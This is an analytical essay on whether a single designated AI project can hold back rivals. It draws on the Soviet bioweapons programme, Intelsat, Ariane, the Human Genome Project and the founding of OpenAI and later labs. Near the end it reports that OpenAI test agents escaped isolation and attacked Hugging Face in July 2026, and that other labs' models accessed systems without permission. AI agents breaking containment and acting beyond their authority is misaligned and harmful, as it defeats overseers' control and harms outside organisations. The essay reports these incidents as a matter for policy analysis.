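Some evidence suggests that the Soviets distrusted the Americans. Former Soviet weapons scientists recalled the KGB, the security service, telling them in briefings that the United States still had an offensive programme and that their country had to match it. When Soviet officials visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, their health minister complained that the visit was superficial. Even a thorough visit could not have disproved the theory, which Zilinskas attributes to some Soviet planners, that the Americans had closed their military laboratories but moved the work to universities and companies.

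American agencies made matters worse. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that the biological programme was continuing in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA didn't learn of this until early 1971, and the campaign ended by the middle of that year.

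It isn't clear whether the lie mattered. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote a long history of the Soviet programme, thought a false belief about American anthrax production may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the disinformation hadn't affected the decision to violate the treaty, a conclusion he based on interviews with Soviet officials and scientists. These claims could both be true if the Soviet Union decided to cheat for its own reasons and then made more anthrax because it thought the Americans were making it.

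Much of the other evidence suggests that the Soviets had motives American honesty wouldn't have removed. The Soviet programme began in 1928, when no other country had one. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence would have known that the Americans had stopped, but military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals get money. Some officers thought the old biological programme was useless, so the general in charge needed a reason to keep it going.

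Soviet biologists also needed money, and they were far behind the West because the state had suppressed genetics until 1964. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one new weapon.

The generals were planning for possible wars with the United States and China, and had reason to want weapons their enemies didn't know about and couldn't defend against. The treaty may even have made cheating more attractive, since a country that secretly keeps a weapon gains most when its rivals have stopped preparing for it.

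All of this is partly guesswork, because the Soviet documents on the decision are still secret and the Biopreparat scientists who spoke to researchers never had the clearance to know how their leaders made it. Most likely, fear of the United States made it easy to win support for the programme, and officers and scientists had their own reasons for promoting it. Researchers who want more chips and officials who want bigger budgets could exaggerate a rival's secret AI work in the same way.

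Inspections might have helped by making secrecy harder, since Zilinskas lists good prospects for secrecy among six factors behind the decision. The Soviet Union might have refused to sign a treaty that allowed inspections, but other countries would then have known not to rely on its promise.

The United States could tolerate being wrong about Soviet compliance because it still had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet systems for delivering germs couldn't reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. A lab or country that stopped developing AI to let a designated leader go ahead might have no comparable protection if a rival secretly kept developing it.

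### One satellite system for the world

Intelsat held rivals back for longer than most people would expect of a voluntary monopoly. The United States was the first country to use communications satellites commercially, and it wanted a single global system. According to *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* (Schwartz, 1986), its aims included sharing the cost with other developed countries, luring poorer ones away from a possible Soviet system and keeping its lead in the technology. Fourteen countries signed an interim agreement in August 1964. Comsat, a company Congress had created two years earlier, was the American member and also managed the system.

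Votes depended on investment, which depended on how much satellite traffic each country expected to have. Comsat started with 61% and the European members together had about 30%, so Comsat could block any decision. The commitment to a single system was weaker. European governments wanted the right to set up their own systems when their national interest required it, a right that Congress had already reserved for the United States in the law that created Comsat. The negotiators put the goal of a single system in the preamble, agreed verbally to use only Intelsat for the time being, and left the issue open for a permanent agreement.

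The technical argument for a monopoly soon weakened. Planners had thought that a global network might need 20 to 50 satellites in low orbits, and that paying for and coordinating them would require worldwide cooperation. In 1965 Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, worked from a much higher orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. Three such satellites could cover most of the world, so a small group of countries could afford its own system.

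The permanent agreement reduced American control. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) based votes on actual use and let no governor on the board cast more than 40% of them. A major decision needed the support of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. A country with 40% could therefore stop the others from reaching two-thirds, but it needed three allies to be sure of blocking a decision.

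The United States had wanted members to promise not to use any other system for international public traffic. France led the opposition, and the two sides compromised. A member that wanted separate international satellites had to consult the others, who would assess whether the new system risked technical problems or "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. Their findings were only recommendations, so Intelsat couldn't legally forbid a rival. Satellites used solely for national security were exempt.

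The compromise worked for about a decade. Members reviewed six separate systems, including an American one for ships and regional ones for Europe, South-East Asia and the Arab states, and concluded each time that Intelsat would not suffer significant harm. The main supporters of regional systems had agreed that such systems shouldn't compete with the global one.

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat, where its low international telephone traffic would have given it few votes. In November 1971 it and eight other socialist countries founded Intersputnik, in which each member had one vote. Intersputnik remained much smaller than Intelsat. The division between them wasn't absolute, and in 1980 Intelsat approved Algeria's plan to use the Soviet-led system for telephone and television.

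The United States eventually broke up Intelsat's monopoly. Five American companies applied to sell satellite links abroad, and on 28 November 1984 President Reagan determined that the national interest required systems separate from Intelsat. American regulators conditionally approved such systems the following July, but kept them out of the public telephone network. One applicant, PanAmSat, launched its first satellite in June 1988, according to Arianespace's *A boost for civil and military communications* (2005).

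*Communication Breakdown?* describes the spread of private satellites and undersea fibre-optic cables that led the United States to seek Intelsat's privatisation in 2000. Intelsat became a private company the next year and later merged with PanAmSat. The Luxembourg operator SES bought it in July 2025. Compass Lexecon (2025), which advised the companies, says the purchase would help them compete with newer rivals such as Starlink.

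Intelsat's pricing probably made it vulnerable to competitors. It charged every user the same rate for a given service, regardless of volume, so that countries with little traffic could afford it. Most of the American applicants wanted to serve the busy routes to Western Europe, where they could offer large customers a better deal without having to serve poor countries. An AI project that used income from its biggest customers to provide cheap access elsewhere would give competitors a similar opening.

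Intelsat's monopoly on the main routes still lasted more than twenty years, which would be long enough for many supporters of a single AI project. Intelsat is Forethought's preferred model for governing AGI. But for most of that time hardly anyone else could launch a satellite, and an AI project might not have that advantage.

### How launch conditions helped create Ariane

In the 1960s, a Western country that wanted to put a communications satellite into high orbit needed an American rocket. The United States used this dependence to protect Intelsat. A presidential directive of September 1965 allowed American agencies to help foreigners with communications satellites only if the foreigners promised in writing to follow Intelsat's rules.

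France and West Germany merged their separate satellite projects into Symphonie in June 1967. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), a declassified memorandum, concludes that they wanted to catch up with American technology, win more Intelsat contracts and gain influence over space communications. Companies outside the United States had received none of the work on Intelsat's first satellite and only 3% on the second generation. Their share had risen to between 28% and 37% by the fourth generation, and the CIA thought Symphonie's sponsors had at least partly succeeded in using the project to win more work.

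The two governments had planned to spend $40 million on Symphonie and launch it in 1969, but by 1970 the cost was almost $130 million and the launch had slipped to 1973. One cause was a requirement to divide contracts equally between French and German companies, which several times forced managers to reassign work. An international AI project that promised each member a fixed share of contracts could lose time for the same reason.

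Engineers had designed the satellites to fly on Europa, a rocket several European countries were building together. Europa failed, so France and West Germany turned to the United States. According to Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*, the State Department forbade any commercial use of Symphonie, and the project's managers were convinced that the department was protecting American industry. Airbus grew out of companies that built the satellites, so it has an interest in this account, but the restriction is consistent with the 1965 directive. Symphonie's two satellites flew on American rockets in December 1974 and August 1975.

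By then Europe had approved Ariane as a replacement for Europa. European governments agreed to build it in July 1973, seventeen months before Symphonie's first flight. American officials had become more flexible in the late 1960s, but in October 1972 Nixon publicly announced a more restrictive launch policy. Since the European governments had not yet operated a restricted satellite, they were reacting to American policy and the negotiations over it.

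Historians generally agree that American policy influenced the decision but differ on how much. European countries had started work on a joint launcher before the 1965 directive, and France wanted independence from the United States in defence and industry as well as in space. Britain preferred to rely on American rockets and predicted in 1966 that Europa would be obsolescent by the end of the decade. Better American terms would have strengthened the British argument. They might have delayed Ariane or made it smaller, but France would probably have kept trying to build its own launcher.

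In May 1966 NASA's head of international affairs had warned that Europe might redirect its whole space effort towards competing with the United States, and advised giving Europeans as little reason as possible to worry about American motives.

Ariane first flew in December 1979, fourteen years after the directive, and later won most of the commercial launch market. It also benefited from later American mistakes. The United States had relied heavily on the space shuttle and stopped using it for commercial satellites after the *Challenger* disaster in 1986. The policy was supposed to protect Intelsat, but it helped create the rocket that launched the first satellite of Intelsat's main rival, PanAmSat. In 2007 Arianespace, the company that sells Ariane launches, reported that the rocket had also launched more than 60% of the Intelsat satellites then in service.

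As with nuclear fuel, allies who depended on an American supplier built their own source. But the United States had fourteen years in which Europe had no working alternative. A supporter of a single AI project could reasonably consider a lead that long a success, provided the project finished its safety work in that time.

### A public project and its private rival

The Human Genome Project attracted a competitor without restricting anyone. It began in 1990 with US government funding and grew to include laboratories in Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China. It aimed to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA by 2005. In 1996 its leaders agreed to put new sequences online within a day, free for anyone to use.

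Craig Venter, who had left the US National Institutes of Health in 1992, thought he could sequence the human genome faster than the public project. The public laboratories divided the genome into large pieces, worked out where each belonged, and then read them one by one. Venter wanted to break up the whole genome, read the fragments and have computers put them in order. He had already done this with a bacterium, but many scientists doubted that it would work on a genome as large and repetitive as the human one. In May 1998 he and a maker of sequencing machines announced a company, soon called Celera, that would finish in three years for about a tenth of the public project's $3 billion budget.

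The public project sped up. Within days the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, greatly increased its funding for the work in Britain. That autumn the American agencies moved the completion date up to 2003 and promised a rough draft by 2001. In March 1999 they moved the draft up to 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000.

Celera deserves some credit for this acceleration. But leading public scientists had already proposed a quicker, rougher approach in the mid-1990s, and both sides benefited from the new machines that Celera's parent company sold.

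Competition lowered the quality of the public project's first result. Its draft omitted about a tenth of the part of the genome that contains most genes, and it had roughly 150,000 gaps. The finished version, which the laboratories described in *Nature* in 2004, had only 341. Celera also took shortcuts. It had planned to read the genome about ten times to catch errors, but it read it about five times and added the public data to its own. Leaders of the public project argued that Celera's method hadn't succeeded independently of that data, but Celera's scientists disputed this.

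The public project's openness helped its rival Celera, which could download the public data every day and didn't have to share its own. Celera sold subscriptions to its database and limited what other researchers could do with the data. The economist Heidi Williams later found that these restrictions reduced research and product development on the affected genes by 20 to 30%. The restrictions stopped mattering once the public laboratories had sequenced the same genes and released the sequences for free. Celera moved into drug development and put its human data in the public domain in 2005.

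The public project limited the damage by continuing to compete. If it had deferred to Celera in 1998 because Celera looked faster, a private company might have controlled access to much of the human genome for years. This is a strong example for critics of a single project, but AI differs because a developer that rushed out a badly made superintelligence might not get a chance to repair it. The public laboratories could publish a rough version of the genome and repair it later because a gap in a DNA sequence doesn't hurt anyone.

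### What the four cases have in common

| Case | What governments designated, restricted or gave up | Who competed or cheated | What they did | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | The US ended its programme in 1969, and a treaty banned the weapons in 1972 | The Soviet Union, a party to the treaty | Expanded a secret programme | 2 years from the American decision, then 18 more until a defector exposed it |
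| Intelsat | One global satellite system, from 1964 | The Soviet bloc, then American companies | Set up Intersputnik, then private systems | 7 years to Intersputnik, 24 to PanAmSat's first satellite |
| Launch conditions | The US limited help with satellites outside Intelsat, from 1965 | France, West Germany and other European countries | Built Ariane | 8 years to the decision, 14 to the first flight |
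| Human Genome Project | A public project to sequence the genome, from 1990 | Celera, led by a former government scientist | Raced it with a different method | 8 years to Celera's founding, 10 to both drafts |

Only one of these rivals, the Soviet bloc's Intersputnik, came from a hostile country that had stayed outside the arrangement. The others were a treaty member, the leading country's own companies, its allies and a scientist who had worked for one of the public project's main funders. A plan for a single AI project that prepared only for foreign enemies would leave out most of these sources of competition.

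The table can't show how often such attempts fail, because its cases are not a random sample. People remember the Human Genome Project partly for its race, and Biopreparat because it was a scandal. A single project that never attracts a rival is less likely to become famous. For instance, after Congress cancelled a large American particle collider in 1993, the United States helped pay for the one at CERN, and nobody built a competitor. Other countries may have been content to share that collider because it offered neither large profits nor weapons, but a fair count would still have to include many cases like it.

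The four cases are also not independent. Intelsat and the launch conditions were parts of the same American policy, and the United States had a leading role in all four cases. A different leader might have provoked either less or more resistance.

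## AI labs founded to be the responsible one

Private companies have also tried to create a trusted leader in AI. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 because they didn't want Google to build AGI first. Google kept working on AGI, and people who later left OpenAI founded at least four more labs.

The reasoning of OpenAI's founders is unusually easy to follow because one of them, Elon Musk, later sued. According to DT Next's *High-wire act*, Musk's 2024 lawsuit accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of putting commercial interests ahead of the public good. OpenAI denied it, and the case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. The lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public, and OpenAI published others to support its side. The public emails are therefore a selective record, and they show what the founders thought of Google but not what Google was planning.

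### A Manhattan Project without Google

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk about starting "a Manhattan Project for AI" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, so he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. He hoped to recruit many of the fifty or so best researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn what start-up employees do if the project succeeded.

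A month later Altman proposed that the lab create the first general AI and use it to give power to individuals, which he thought was the safest future. Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, would govern the lab. The five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world whenever that wasn't obvious, and Musk agreed to the whole proposal.

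The plan was to develop advanced AI first and then prevent anyone from dominating. If it had worked, five unelected people would have held the power they meant to distribute, at least for a while.

The competitor they feared most was DeepMind, a London lab that Google had bought in 2014. Musk wrote in February 2016 that it was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he said its philosophy was one mind ruling the world. But DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in a 2022 interview for the lab's own podcast that he had always imagined pausing work on performance as AGI came close and asking the world's best scientists to study the systems. He would have needed Google's agreement, and DeepMind had already tried for years to become more independent of Google and failed.

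OpenAI was competing with DeepMind before it had done any research. Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary from $175,000 to $275,000.

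A few weeks later, a correspondent whose name is redacted warned Musk that publishing AI research openly might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

### Fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

By 2017 the founders had decided that they needed far more computing power. In July Sutskever proposed expanding from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. He also wanted an "overwhelming hardware advantage", which might come from exclusive access to a start-up's new chip design. The same month Greg Brockman, another founder, set out a plan for the organisation to be a nonprofit until the end of the year, a company from 2018, and a government project at some later date, which he marked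 with two question marks.

The founders couldn't agree on who should own and control the company. OpenAI (2024) says Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive. Musk's own emails describe a little milder arrangement, in which he would "unequivocally have initial control" but this would change quickly as the board grew to perhaps sixteen members and his share of the votes fell to a quarter.

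Brockman and Sutskever didn't believe Musk would give up control. On 20 September 2017 they told him that his behaviour in the negotiations showed how much absolute control mattered to him. Musk had worried that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared that worry, so they thought it made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator. They also told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement, because his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. They admitted that they had avoided the question of control partly because they expected to make money. Musk replied within ten minutes that he'd had enough, and stopped funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

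This is strong evidence for Cotton-Barratt's worry about power changing people. The founders hadn't built anything close to AGI, yet the prospect of controlling it had already damaged their trust in each other. But nobody got absolute control. Brockman and Sutskever objected even though they knew they might lose Musk as a partner, so people inside a project can sometimes restrain its leaders. They had good alternatives elsewhere, though, which employees of the world's only AGI project might not have.

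Musk wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was on a path to "certain failure" compared with Google, and he left the board the next month. He wanted to attach the lab to his car company, Tesla. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, thought OpenAI's funding could never match Google's. He argued that a lab that couldn't compete but kept publishing its research might make things worse, because Google could immediately copy every advance and use it on a larger scale.

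OpenAI eventually found the money by giving up part of what was supposed to make it trustworthy. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman's public explanation in 2017 of why OpenAI was a nonprofit: "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". In 2019 OpenAI set up a company inside the nonprofit that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return. In October 2025 it removed the limit and turned the company into a public benefit corporation, a business that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft now owns 27% of it, according to Fortune (2026).

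Fortune also found that OpenAI had changed its mission statement six times in nine years of tax filings, and that the latest version no longer mentioned safety. OpenAI says it changed the wording to serve the same goal, and it still refers to safety elsewhere. The nonprofit kept some real powers over safety. The changes in wording are weak evidence about how OpenAI behaves, but they show how easily a lab can rewrite its stated purpose.

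### The labs that followed

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. They wanted a company that put safety first and thought building one would be more productive than arguing with OpenAI's leaders. They also believed that safety researchers needed to work on the most capable models, so Anthropic would have to train some. At first it tried not to speed up AI development. Anthropic has said that it trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it.

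OpenAI then released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic, which had held back its first model, released Claude the following March. By April 2026, Anthropic had become perhaps the most serious threat to OpenAI's business. DT Next reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $30 billion by then, compared with $24 billion for OpenAI.

In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter asking labs to pause training more powerful models for at least six months. OpenAI dates the founding of Musk's lab, xAI, to the same month. Musk said he was creating a third option besides Google and OpenAI, which was close to Altman's reason for starting OpenAI. He also argued that an AI built to understand the universe would probably want to preserve humanity because it would find people interesting. xAI has since become part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

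Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence with two partners. They said it would make only one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its structure would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. The company raised about $3 billion in its first year without a product on sale. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 and raised about $2 billion in its first big round. Murati emphasized making AI understandable and adaptable more than being the safe alternative, so her lab belongs less clearly in this group.

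Every founder except Murati thought powerful AI was coming anyway, distrusted the people closest to building it, and decided to build it too. None of the older labs stopped when a new one appeared. Judged as attempts to create a single trusted leader, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all failed, though only OpenAI's founders clearly set out to reach powerful AI first. Safe Superintelligence might still succeed, but its founding hasn't persuaded anyone else to stop.

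### Would the rivals have appeared anyway?

Several labs might have competed even if nobody had founded OpenAI. Google had more than one AI group in 2015, Facebook had its own, and China announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. Sutskever and Karpathy both thought progress depended mainly on computing power, which Google had plenty of. If they were right, other companies would have found the same methods as chips improved.

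But OpenAI probably brought some of this forward. It trained many of the people who founded the next labs. The emails show that it bid up researchers' pay, and they describe DeepMind using one of its published algorithms in 2017, the kind of free help that Karpathy warned about. ChatGPT had a more obvious effect. Google had built chatbots but been reluctant to release them. Within months of ChatGPT's release, it released a competitor and merged its two main AI groups. Someone else would probably have released a popular chatbot eventually, but it might have taken another year or two, which could matter a great deal if safety research needs the time.

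The later labs depended more directly on OpenAI. Anthropic's founders had learned to train large language models there, and Sutskever could raise money for a company with no product largely because of his work at OpenAI and Google. Without OpenAI, these founders might have stayed at Google or in universities. Musk is the exception, since he was already considering a major expansion of Tesla's AI work in 2018 and could have paid for a lab regardless of what OpenAI did.

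Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, thinks the founding of OpenAI did enormous damage. He wrote in 2021 that a spirit of cooperation had been developing in the field and that Musk had destroyed it by making everyone argue about who would own AI. In his view, it doesn't much matter who builds a superintelligence that nobody can control.

The emails partly support him. Brockman wrote in 2018 that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, a body for cooperation between companies, to "steal OpenAI's thunder". Whether or not that was true, OpenAI's leaders were suspicious enough to see an offer of cooperation as a competitive move. In the worked example based on Armstrong and colleagues' model, this kind of hostility did much more harm than an extra competitor. It is harder to show that cooperation would have lasted without OpenAI,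 because Google's shareholders had their own reasons to want its research turned into products.

OpenAI's defenders can reply that a monopoly was the more immediate danger. Brockman argued in 2016 that if many AI systems had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. If Google had been the only serious developer, the public might have learned about the technology much later, and nobody outside the company could have built anything comparable. But the founders seem to have overestimated how close Google was. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called a deep mind would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and that it was better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. The Manhattan Project's leaders made a similar mistake about Germany. If Google was still many years from AGI in 2015, there was time to try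 something other than founding a competitor.

Careful labs may also raise standards, because a lab with working models and a safety policy is harder to dismiss than a researcher proposing one. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic's example wasn't the only cause, because the British government had asked companies for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023.

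Both sides could be partly right, since a new lab can improve its rivals' safety practices while leaving less time to apply them. OpenAI's founding probably did more to speed up the race than to improve safety, because it brought more talent and money into the field and gave later labs an example to follow. The balance is less clear for Anthropic, because the race was already under way when it started and for two years it was fairly cautious about adding to it.

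### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI tried to prevent a race between itself and a safer project. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that the lab wanted to build safe AGI and wasn't willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire" race. In April 2018 (Willison, 2026), OpenAI published its Charter, which made a promise along those lines. People often call this promise the merge-and-assist clause, though it doesn't mention a merger.

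In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." OpenAI also says it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build AGI that benefits everyone.

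This is an unusual promise for a company to make, and the trigger is more definite than most statements about AGI. It still leaves a lot undecided:

- OpenAI doesn't say who would estimate the rival's chances. Experts could look at the same evidence and arrive at 20% or 70%, and the rival might not show anyone its best model.
- The rival has to get close "before we do". If OpenAI and a competitor each had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, both would pass the threshold, but OpenAI could reasonably say that neither was ahead. The clause is least likely to apply in a close race, which is the situation it was supposed to prevent.
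- "Value-aligned" could mean that the project wants to benefit humanity, or that it agrees with OpenAI about how. Anthropic would be an obvious candidate on the first reading, but its founders left because they disagreed with OpenAI.
- Assisting could mean publishing some safety research, or it could mean handing over staff, chips and model weights. The rival might not want the help.

The Charter also commits OpenAI to being at the cutting edge, on the grounds that advocating safety isn't enough to influence how AGI turns out. This is compatible with promising to step aside if a better project gets there first. But OpenAI itself has to judge when that has happened, and a company that has spent years trying to win will find it hard to recognise.

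Stepping aside has also become much more expensive. In 2018 OpenAI was a nonprofit with no investors. By April 2026 it was worth $852 billion on paper, according to DT Next. Its nonprofit arm, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about $130 billion of the company's shares when *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) described the restructuring. The nonprofit will receive more if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (Not For Private Gain, 2025) objects that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution might be better for the public.

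### Which principles govern OpenAI?

The clause almost disappeared in the restructuring. OpenAI's first plan, in December 2024, didn't mention keeping the Charter. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise nonprofits in those states, then negotiated conditions for allowing the restructuring. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), one condition was that the new company would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this one of the key concessions.

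Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring, welcomed this but pointed out that the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally. The attorneys general could still take action if OpenAI ignored its agreement with them. But it isn't clear that a court would order a company to help a competitor based on a promise with so many undefined terms.

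Then in April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new set of principles that lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, and doesn't mention stepping aside for anyone. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, noticed the omission at the time. The closest replacement is a statement that OpenAI may sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. That might lead to a joint pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to letting another lab lead.

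The new text fits a change in Altman's thinking. He wrote the same month that AGI had a "ring of power" that made people do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology widely so that nobody had the ring. The principles say that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone. Someone who believes this has less reason to help another lab, even a careful one, become the only leader. OpenAI is also now one of the labs with the most to lose from the old promise, so the change, though principled, serves its interests.

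OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained whether the Charter or its new principles take precedence. Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but his post doesn't withdraw the Charter or explain how the two fit together. The Charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website in June. That month OpenAI (2026) told policymakers that the five new principles guide its work. In September Not For Private Gain (2026) asked the company to confirm that it still stood by the clause and to say what it had done to prepare to use it.

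The Charter has more formal authority than OpenAI's new principles, because adopting the Charter's principles was a condition of the restructuring and OpenAI hasn't announced that it has dropped them. But the new principles are probably a better guide to what the company would do. A rival that expected help from OpenAI would be relying on a promise that OpenAI no longer repeats when it describes how it works.

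If OpenAI wanted to honour the clause, its structure might allow it. Delaware requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not investors' interests, on questions of safety and security. If standing down counts as a safety decision, the directors could do it even if investors lost money. But *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which comes from critics of the company, notes that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Two-thirds of the shareholders can also vote to remove up to a third of the company's board in any year.

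### Anthropic's lead condition

Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The argument for this is reasonable. If a careful lab stops while it is level with others, less careful labs take the lead, and the world may be no safer. Fudenberg and Koh's model also has the leader slowing down while its rival catches up. But each lab can use the same reasoning, and if none has a significant lead, none pauses. Competition between similar labs makes a significant lead less likely, and Anthropic's founding added another such lab.

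OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safe rival that came close to AGI first and to help it instead, and Anthropic might now pause if it is far enough ahead. If Anthropic came close to AGI first and OpenAI kept its promise, Anthropic would lose its nearest competitor and might have a big enough lead to pause. This would be a voluntary version of a single project, though Google, SpaceX and the Chinese labs would also have to be far behind or willing to stop. However, OpenAI may have abandoned its promise, and it would also have to accept that Anthropic deserved the help.

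### Who would lead now?

For several years OpenAI had a reputation for being far ahead. If the other labs had agreed in early 2023 to defer to the front-runner, they would have stood aside for OpenAI. That November its board fired Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it, then reinstated him days later, after almost all the staff threatened to leave. The other labs would have learned how weak OpenAI's oversight was only after giving up their chance to compete.

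By April 2026 the others had caught up, according to DT Next, and which lab led depended on the measure. Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI, but OpenAI had more than 900 million regular users and, at the end of 2025, more chips than Anthropic. Desmarais reported that Anthropic was valued at about $800 billion, roughly the same as OpenAI. None of these figures shows which lab has the most capable unreleased model or is closest to AGI. If the lead can change within a couple of years, a lab that deferred to today's leader might soon find it had picked the wrong one.

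It has also become harder to say which lab is the responsible one. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Around 700 of them took part. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI staff had noticed as early as May that agents were communicating with each other, but didn't understand what it meant. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and made it public before OpenAI realised that its own models had carried it out. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems without permission, after being accidentally left in environments that weren't properly isolated.

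These incidents don't show that the three companies are equally careless. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's arguably the most serious, though it is critical of OpenAI and may be biased. But a lab founded out of concern that OpenAI wasn't careful enough had a related failure the same year. Good intentions weren't enough to prevent it, so choosing a leader by its founders' values would be a mistake.

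Governments have also become less trusting of OpenAI. California sued it in November 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public and that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A month earlier, eight other states had sued over the safety of its products, mainly for young people. Idaho's attorney general alleged that OpenAI had won users by misleading them into thinking it was responsible, as Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* reports. No court has ruled on these claims, but if Idaho is right, a reputation for responsibility is worth money, so every lab has a reason to seek one whether or not it deserves it.

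Some evidence favors OpenAI. The chair of its safety committee testified in the Musk trial that the committee had formally asked to delay two model releases and that nobody had resisted. The company called the July attack a warning shot and promised stronger controls. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). By November it was calling for limits on every frontier lab, which wouldn't require anyone to choose a leader.

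Supporters of a single project can point out that several labs made similar mistakes within months of each other, as one would expect if every project is another chance for something to go wrong. Critics can respond that an outside company found the attack and made it public. If one project had been responsible for all advanced AI and had kept its models and mistakes secret, people might have taken much longer to find out.

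## Proposals and moves towards a national project

People were calling for an American national AI project well before the incidents of 2026 made the labs look careless. Some proposals would put one organisation in charge of all frontier AI, while others would mostly give the existing companies more money. By early December 2026 the US government had told its agencies to use more AI, threatened one lab and set up task forces, but it hadn't announced a merger or told any lab to stop competing.

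### A forecast and a recommendation

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner presented "The Project" mainly as a prediction. He expected officials to do little until something frightened them and then act in a hurry, as they did in March 2020, when Congress spent trillions responding to the pandemic. The shock might be an AI that helped novices make biological weapons, one that hacked critical systems by itself, or the discovery of Chinese spies in a leading lab. He thought the mood in Washington would change around 2026 or 2027.

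The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was fairly close to the hacking he imagined, though Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure. In the following months the government responded to this and other incidents with a voluntary accord and a task force, much less than he expected. His forecast runs to 2028, so it may still come true.

Aschenbrenner wants the government in charge partly because he thinks regulators would be too slow during an intelligence explosion. He imagines researchers getting ambiguous results about whether their AI is safe and wanting to delay the next training run by three months, just as intelligence reports show that China has stolen the model weights. Somebody would need the authority to decide whether to wait. But a president would feel the pressure to beat China at least as strongly as a company's chief executive would, so the government might not decide more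 carefully. Aschenbrenner admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent.

He also wants allies to join, on the model of the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. Quebec is an awkward precedent, because Congress shut Britain out three years after Churchill signed. Allies that knew this history would probably want a firmer commitment than a president's promise.

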